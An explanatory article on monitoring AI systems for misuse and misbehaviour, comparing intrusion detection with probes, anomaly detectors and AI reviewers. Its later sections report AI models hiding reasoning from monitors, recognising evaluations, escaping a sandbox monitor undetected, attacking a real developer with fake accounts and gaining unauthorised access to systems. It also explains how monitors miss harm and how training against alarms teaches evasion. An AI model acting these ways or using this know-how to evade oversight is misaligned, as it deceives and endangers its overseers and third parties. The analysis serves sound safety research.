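The detection rate on live traffic is unknown. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of chats in a public collection. Combining the probe with a language-model classifier worked better than combining two such classifiers, probably because the probe reads activations while the classifiers read text, and their scores were less closely correlated.

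Google DeepMind's cascade for cyber misuse works differently. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected has two thresholds. It clears anything below the lower one and flags anything above the upper one, and a language model decides the cases in between. Unlike the cascade in the worked example, this arrangement can recover an attack that the probe alone would have narrowly missed. The two monitors had different strengths:

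| Type of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over several messages | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |

Kramár and colleagues combined false alarms and misses into one error score. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a miss because attacks are so rare. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error score than either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide. Such a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on everything.

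The clearest figures for both stages come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code is a programming agent, and in auto mode a language model checks its riskier actions before they run. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err towards blocking. If this check blocks an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning through the case. The quick check had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% on real actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions. The two checks together had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and missed 17%.

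The miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, these rates would give a precision of about 2%. That is tolerable here because a false alarm usually does very little harm. The agent learns why its action was blocked and tries another way.

All three systems depend on knowledge of what harm looks like. Google trained its probes on attack requests that security experts had labelled, and Anthropic trained its classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules. Auto mode's language model follows written rules too, and Anthropic tuned it on labelled incidents. The three systems' results therefore don't show that a cascade of purely unsupervised monitors would work.

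Two anomaly detectors may well share most of their errors. In EleutherAI's tests, a score based on sparse autoencoder features gave almost the same results as Mahalanobis distance, so using one to check the other would help very little.

A supervised classifier placed behind an anomaly detector may dismiss the unfamiliar harms that the detector was meant to find. If the detector flagged 64.2% of new harms and the classifier caught 31.3% of those, which is the average for Feng and colleagues' guard model, the two together would detect only about 20% of new harms. For new harms, the second stage needs to be a person or a model whose instructions go beyond a list of known harms.

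### Waiting for more evidence

Developers can also combine alarms about the same user or session. Suppose one user in 10,000 is harmful and all of that user's messages are harmful. With the first-stage monitor from the example, every alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 12.8, and every message without an alarm multiplies them by 0.38. If errors are independent, the probability that a user is harmful rises quickly:

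| Alarms in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the user is harmful | 0.13% | 1.6% | 17% | 73% |

If the message after the fourth alarm did not trigger another, the probability would fall to 51%. The rule is also slow, since only 17% of harmful users would trigger an alarm on each of their first four messages.

False alarms about one person are rarely independent. Someone who writes in an unfamiliar language may trigger an alarm with every message. If one harmless user in 1,000 is like this, then among a million users about 1,000 harmless ones would trigger four alarms in a row, compared with 17 harmful users. Precision would be 1.7% instead of the 73% expected if false alarms were independent.

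*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) derives the optimal time to wait after an alarm before acting. Because this policy is hard to apply, the paper also derives a simpler, "myopic" one. In simulations, the myopic policy did better than "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of alarms, and a Bayes policy, which presumably acts once the probability of an attack is high enough.

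Auto mode in Claude Code has something like an m-strike rule. It escalates to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Escalation can wait because auto mode has already blocked each suspicious action. A monitor that only observes would let harm continue while alarms accumulated, and a single message or command can do serious damage.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a more flexible way to add up evidence in a simulated company network. Each person, device or program has a risk $r$ between 0 and 1. A new signal of weight $w$ changes it to

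$$1-(1-r)(1-w),$$

and the risk halves every six hours. Two signals of weight 0.5 in quick succession raise the risk to 0.75, above the alarm threshold of 0.7. If they come six hours apart, the risk only reaches 0.625.

Canale also gave less weight to signals that occur often. In the stronger version, a rule that fires 90 times a day gets a tenth of its normal weight. Strengthening this discount cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day, while the share of attacks detected stayed at 62%. Simple signatures found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. However, the simulation had unusually complete logs. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detectors found attack activity only once when limited to ten false alarms a day.

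The same trade-off occurs within a single prompt. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on attack requests placed inside very long prompts. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that used its highest single-token scores missed none but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The probe they selected, which averages scores over ten-token windows and uses the highest average, missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary prompts. The probes differed in other ways too, but the results suggest that a monitor should combine evidence over a stretch about as long as the harm it is meant to detect.

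### What an alarm should tell its reviewer

An anomaly score alone gives a reviewer little information about what caused the alarm. An intrusion detector can at least name the traffic statistics it reconstructed worst. The numbers in an activation have no such names, so a reviewer could not interpret a list of the largest errors.

Auto mode's mistakes suggest that an alarm should show what the user asked for, what the agent was about to do, and whether that action was reversible. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the language model had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

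The model should also receive facts from outside the conversation. For example, uploading code is routine if the destination is private but may be a leak if it is public. After tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, Anthropic gave the model more of this context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that such changes cut the miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. Network analysts need similar local knowledge to recognise a benign trigger.

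But more information can also make a reviewer less effective. Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's comments or tool results. When Anthropic included them, the reviewer performed worse on dangerous actions.

### Explaining activations in words

An alarm based on activations would be easier to review if it came with a description of what the model was representing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents autoencoders whose compressed form is ordinary text. One language model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

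These descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker long before it answered. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. A high reconstruction error could have shown that something was unusual, but it would not have pointed to this cause.

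The descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records included a specific source that was not in the text. General themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A reviewer can check claims about the conversation by reading it, but cannot check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way. An analyst with five minutes per alarm might easily accept a plausible but false explanation.

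Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to detect when a model privately suspects that it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged it if any token's description mentioned such a suspicion. This flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. In intrusion detection, these would be benign triggers. The descriptions were accurate enough to identify the topic, but a person had to read the sessions to see why it came up.

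On a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the method detected less suspicion than the model expressed openly, because the sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't consider the measurements calibrated, but recommend using them to compare conditions. They use the descriptions mainly to audit models and generate hypotheses, which they then check by other methods.

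Such descriptions could therefore provide part of the context that intrusion alarms lack. They might show a reviewer that a model was thinking about how to get past a grader. They can't show whether a user had permission to delete a database unless that information was already in the conversation. Describing one activation takes a language model of the same design as the monitored one, which is too much compute for screening all traffic, so the descriptions would fit better in the second stage of a cascade.

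### Can AI reviewers replace people?

Security companies already advertise AI systems that investigate alarms from start to finish, according to *CORTEX* (2025). The evidence that these systems work is mixed so far, but if they do, the number of analysts would no longer limit how many alarms a team can check.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of AI reviewer, all based on the 2025 model GPT-4.1, on 1,247 alarms. The reviewers could search the surrounding logs before dismissing an alarm or passing it to an analyst. Each dismissed at least 40.4% of the 225 alarms that came from attacks.

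The reviewers often treated a failed search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One dismissed 98.6% of the attack alarms for which its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% of other attack alarms. Asking a reviewer to check its own decisions made them less accurate. One corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 correct decisions to wrong ones.

All five reviewers missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alarms. Even the worst reviewer missed only 70.2% of them, and if each had missed attacks independently at its own rate, we would expect all five to miss fewer than 20. But each of the other 199 was caught by at least one reviewer, so most mistakes depended on how the reviewer had investigated.

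Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alarm than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of the attack alarms and sent 18.4% of all alarms to analysts, including about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. At that rate for harmless alarms, the roughly 14,000 daily alarms at the supercomputing centre would shrink to about 165, which two people could review in a day.

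This result probably won't hold as well on other data. The researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alarms. The sample was also unusually easy to sort, since two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alarms and no harmless ones. Passing on only the alarms from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alarms with no false alarms, although choosing those rules requires knowing which alarms were attacks.

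Newer models do better on small tests. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 alarms, half of them real attacks, and it judged 98 correctly. In another set, it caught four of five attacks and recognised all 30 false alarms. It made no mistakes on the 80 false alarms in the two sets, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could still be nearly 4%.

In Canale's larger simulation, a language model dismissed 90% of the false alarms it reviewed, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. A reviewer with these rates, used as the second stage in the worked example, would leave 5,000 false alarms instead of 500. Overall detection would fall to between 36% and 44%, and precision would stay below 1%.

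Canale got better results by sending the highest-risk alarms straight to analysts and letting the model dismiss others only when its confidence was very high. With Gemini 4 as the reviewer, the full system detected 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In three new simulations, the system detected 57% of attacks and the model dismissed four. The system detected only 17% of attacks when they were of types that Canale had not used for tuning.

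Human reviewers also miss dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked by only 0.6 percentage points over auto mode alone, because the testers caught just six commands that auto mode missed.

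The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, refusals fell over the course of a session, as one would expect from alarm fatigue. The study is good evidence for automating frequent, routine approvals. It is weaker evidence about trained analysts with time to investigate, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

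AI review also gives people the new task of finding alarms that the reviewer wrongly dismissed. In the original cascade example, the second stage dismisses about 49,500 alarms, only six of them harmful. Someone who checked dismissed alarms at random would have to read about 7,700 to find one mistake. Planting simulated attacks among the alarms measures the miss rate faster, provided the simulated attacks resemble real ones.

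### Choosing what to label

An anomaly score can also be useful without raising an alarm. Developers can use it to choose which conversations people should label, then use the labels to train a classifier or recalibrate the detector. A wrong choice wastes a few minutes of a labeller's time and doesn't affect the user, so a false-alarm rate of 5% matters much less than it would if the score were used to block conversations.

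Few of the flagged conversations will be harmful, but the harmless ones are also useful because they show which kinds of ordinary use the detector mistakes for anomalies. Feng and colleagues found with Swahili that a few such examples can stop most false alarms of one kind. In Chen and colleagues' test, unfamiliar harmless responses formed a few clusters, so labelling a few examples from each cluster could explain many alarms. The 1,000 highest scores, by contrast, might all come from the same harmless source.

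Network data offers some support for this approach. Yang and colleagues found that rare patterns among the supercomputing centre's alarms could help separate successful attacks from the rest. An unusual alarm is still a weak sign of an attack, but analysts who can't read every alarm can reasonably start with the unusual ones.

If developers label only high-scoring conversations, a classifier trained on them will have no examples of harm that looks ordinary, such as insecure code. Developers also can't estimate the base rate of harm from such a sample. They can reduce both problems by adding labels for some randomly chosen conversations, although very few of these will be harmful.

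## What happens when users or the monitored model adapt?

Developers calibrate a monitor on past events, so its measured error rates hold only if future events resemble past ones. The bound Gao uses for calibration sets, for instance, assumes that the calibration examples and the later events are independent samples from the same source. Ordinary shifts in traffic can break this assumption, and people who change their behaviour to avoid an alarm also break it.

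When users or the monitored model adapt, they mostly affect the detection rate, because the false-alarm rate depends on harmless events, which hostile users don't control. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the monitor raised about 50,000 false alarms and 64 correct ones. If everyone behind the harmful conversations adapted and the correct alarms stopped, the total number of alarms would fall by about 0.1%, which an operator would probably not notice.

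Both rates can change if harmful events get into the data that developers treat as normal.

### Attacks in the training data

Kitsune treats all traffic during training as harmless. Mirsky and colleagues warn that an attacker already on the network at that point may escape detection, because the autoencoders learn the attacker's traffic as normal. They suggest running a signature-based detector alongside Kitsune, since signatures don't depend on a local baseline. They also propose scoring each new event before training on it and skipping any with a high score, which might let Kitsune keep learning indefinitely.

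This filter depends on the detector it is meant to protect. According to the slides for *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination*, a false alarm removes a harmless new example that the detector needed to keep up with changes in the network, while a missed attack enters the training data as normal. Retraining can therefore reinforce both kinds of error.

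Contamination can also spoil the threshold. Suppose an operator puts the threshold where a share $\alpha$ of the calibration scores exceed it, but a share $\varepsilon$ of the calibration examples are really attacks, all with scores above the threshold. The false-alarm rate on harmless events is then

$$\frac{\alpha-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 1%, contamination of 0.01% hardly matters, because the false-alarm rate is still 0.99%. Contamination of 0.5% halves the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold above the level the operator intended, so more attacks will go undetected.

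In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) measured how much contaminated training data weakens the PCA detector that Lakhina and colleagues had applied to backbone traffic. Operators have to retrain such a detector regularly because traffic changes, and each retraining can let in contaminated data. After training on clean data, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated attacks. It missed 28% when contamination had raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% during training, and it did little better than guessing when the increase was 20%. In three of four tests with contamination spread over several weeks, discarding the data that the previous week's model had flagged removed only about 5% of the contamination.

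PCA is vulnerable because it looks for the patterns that account for the most variance. Variance squares each deviation from the mean, so a few extreme values can change it a lot. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the mean with the median, and variance with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their median. They also set the threshold using medians and a distribution with longer tails than the normal distribution, because the detector's errors had longer tails too.

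Suppose five harmless training scores run from 8 to 12, and then two attacks with scores of 40 get into the training data. Medians help here because the median score stays between 8 and 12. Multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.486 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when data are normally distributed.

| Training scores | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Median + 3 × 1.486 × MAD |
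|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 14.7 | 14.5 |
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 40, 40 | 62.7 | 19.9 |

On clean data the two thresholds are almost the same. After contamination, another attack with a score of 40 would go undetected under the first threshold but not the second.

Rubinstein and colleagues report that their defence barely changed false alarms or missed attacks when the training data were clean, and did far better than ordinary PCA when the data were contaminated. It also protected nearly all routes through the network. Robust fitting is therefore a precaution that sacrifices little accuracy on clean data, although the evidence comes from simulated attacks on data from one network. Contamination may also do less damage to other detectors. The slides on deep autoencoders report that it affected detection by autoencoders less than detection by PCA and similar methods. *Adversarial Anomaly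 Detection* estimates how many contaminated examples would make three other types of detector fail, which could help an operator decide whether a detector is robust enough to use.

Robust fitting can cause false alarms in language model monitoring, because it reduces the influence of any small group of unusual examples, including harmless ones. A chat service that fitted its baseline this way might treat its few Swahili conversations as contamination and keep raising alarms about them.

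Developers of AI monitors also struggle to find clean data. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeatedly adjusted a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests to reduce false alarms. AISI treats the number of attempts found as a lower bound because the monitor may have missed some, so transcripts that such a monitor clears could still contain cheating. The problem is worse where misbehaviour is common. For instance, a detector fitted to unfiltered transcripts of Claude Fable 5.1's training could learn to treat the model's habit of looking for answers outside the task's materials as normal.

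### Users who change their prompts

A user who gets blocked can try again with different wording. Many who do are responding to a false alarm, and their rewording gradually changes normal traffic. Others are looking for a version of a harmful request that raises no alarm.

A detection rate for single messages overstates the protection against persistent users. If a monitor catches a share $D$ of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent, a user needs an average of

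$$\frac{1}{1-D}$$

attempts before one gets through. At a detection rate of 64.2%, that is 2.8 attempts, which raise 1.8 alarms on the way. At 99%, it is 100 attempts and 99 alarms. Users who learn from each alarm will need fewer. Even so, a high detection rate gives the operator many chances to notice a persistent user, provided that the operator links alarms from the same account.

Safeguards can be useful even if someone can eventually get around them. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, reports that every system the institute tested could be bypassed in some way. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for requests in general, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. These results concern whole safety systems rather than anomaly detectors.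 Determined adversaries have also weakened monitors that read activations.

### Model updates

When developers update a model, the same prompt produces different activations. A detector fitted to the old activations may then have an inaccurate baseline for what is normal.

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is 16. The false-alarm rate is about 0.13%. If an update to the monitored model moves the mean to 12, the rate rises to 2.3%, and somebody will probably notice 17 times as many false alarms. If the update moves the mean to 8 instead, the rate falls to 0.003%. If harmful scores have moved down as well, the monitor now misses more harm, even though the lower false-alarm rate looks like an improvement.

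Gao notes that the calibration bound applies to a fixed scoring method and doesn't cover repeated redeployments in which developers adapt the system. Even without such adaptation, the chance of setting at least one bad threshold grows with the number of calibrations. If each calibration has a 5% chance of exceeding its false-alarm limit, the chance that at least one of 20 independent calibrations does so is 64%.

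A modest amount of extra calibration data can reduce this risk. To keep the overall chance of failure at 5% across 20 updates, a developer can allow each update a 0.25% chance. For a false-alarm limit of 1%, this raises the number of harmless examples needed from 299 to 597. The developer can run the same stored prompts through each new model, as long as they still represent real use and weren't used to train the model or adjust the monitor. If the monitor scores responses as well as prompts, someone has to check that the new responses are harmless.

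### Training a model to avoid alarms

A developer may be tempted to train a model by lowering its reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The model can then earn the same increase in reward by misbehaving less or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 training tasks and the monitor catches 64 of them. After training, the monitor raises no alarms. The model may have stopped misbehaving, or it may have stopped only in the 64 cases that the monitor could detect. It may also misbehave as often as before, but in ways that keep the anomaly score low. The developer can't tell from the absence of alarms how many cases remain, and the number could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The old detection rate of 64% no longer applies, because training has changed the behavior on which it was measured.

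Reconstruction error is a particularly risky training signal because it measures only how far the activations are from a baseline. Penalising it rewards a model for having ordinary-looking activations, whatever the model does. The penalty also applies to tasks that are unusual but harmless. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 45 of the 900 harmless tasks would lose reward, and the model might learn to avoid unfamiliar languages or subjects.

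Developers can put the same pressure on a model without meaning to. If they train several versions and keep the one that raises the fewest alarms, they may select the one whose misbehaviour the monitor is worst at detecting. One precaution is to keep a second monitor, or a human review of randomly chosen tasks, out of training and selection. If alarms from the first monitor fall much faster than the misbehaviour found by this independent check, the first monitor has probably become less useful.

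Developers can still use alarms during training. If they trace an alarm to faulty training examples, like those behind the Russian answers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated, correcting the examples removes a cause of the behaviour without rewarding the model for a low anomaly score.

### Models that recognise tests

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

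A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In the audit that cheema discusses, awareness of a test influenced one of Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

If a model recognises tests, the detector's threshold can be wrong even if this recognition never changes the model's behaviour. When the model suspects it is being tested in nearly every calibration transcript, the detector learns to treat activations that include this suspicion as normal. The suspicion may be absent in ordinary use, as it seemed to be in nearly all the coding sessions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked with another model. The detector could then flag harmless conversations as anomalous.

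A developer could try to calibrate only on test runs in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested. If the model showed suspicion in 96% of runs, 1,000 runs would leave about 40, fewer than the 59 needed for a false-alarm limit of 5%. A limit of 1% would take roughly 7,500 runs in total. The remaining runs might also be unrepresentative, since something about them kept the model from showing suspicion.

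Setting the threshold on harmless conversations from real use is better because it gives a realistic false-alarm rate. But developers usually have to measure the detection rate on misbehaviour that they provoke in tests. They will have few examples if the model behaves well whenever a conversation looks like a test. If the model still misbehaves but its activations differ from those in real use, the measured detection rate will be wrong.

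Safety improvements can be hard to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer who was not part of the test. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

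A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For the same reason, a monitor shouldn't discount an alarm just because the model seems to think it is being tested.

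### What AI developers can read, rerun and retrain

AI developers can read the activations of the model they monitor, whereas network operators have no such access to an attacker's thinking. This access may become more important as text reveals less. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. In such a case, a monitor that reads only text has no intermediate steps to check, but those steps must still leave some trace in the activations. It doesn't follow that an anomaly score would pick up anything useful from that trace.

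Monitors given only a model's actions also do worse with newer models. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

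Developers can also rerun an event. Järviniemi and colleagues could change one detail of a scenario at a time and see whether the model still attacked. A network operator can replay recorded traffic through a detector but can't make the intruder repeat the break-in under slightly different conditions.

Stored transcripts let developers search for harm they missed at first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Kitsune discards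 each packet after scoring it, so it could not support such a search.

Developers can retrain the model that caused the alarm, while a network operator can only block an intruder or repair the weakness that let the intruder in. Retraining can remove a harmful behaviour from every future conversation, but it also makes the monitor's baseline outdated. If developers use the alarm as the training signal, the model can learn to avoid detection.

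### Copies with the same blind spot

Developers lose some of these advantages when the monitor and the agent are copies of the same model. According to AISI, one frontier AI agent typically monitors another. Copies may fail to recognise the same kind of harm, so the monitor would be weakest where the agent is most likely to go wrong. Anthropic's large search has this weakness, because Claude reviewed transcripts of Claude models. But the scan that chose those transcripts looked for web and network addresses, so it didn't depend on Claude's judgement.

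Adding copies of the same reviewer helps less than adding reviewers whose errors are independent. Ten independent reviewers that each miss 10% of harmful cases would all miss the same one only once in ten billion cases, while ten copies that always make the same decision would still miss 10%. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can reach different conclusions about the same case.

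A blind spot is also more useful to an attacker when it is shared. Kitsune trains separately on each network's traffic, so an intruder who goes unnoticed on one network may set off alarms on another. A chat service may use the same monitor for millions of users, and a harmful request that it misses once is likely to get past it again.

Developers can look for this problem by giving several monitors the same known cases and counting the misses they share, such as the 26 attack alarms that all five GPT-4.1 reviewers missed in Tsegai and colleagues' study. A monitor built on another company's model or on a different kind of signal may share fewer misses with the others, but developers have to measure this, because models from different companies can learn from much of the same text.
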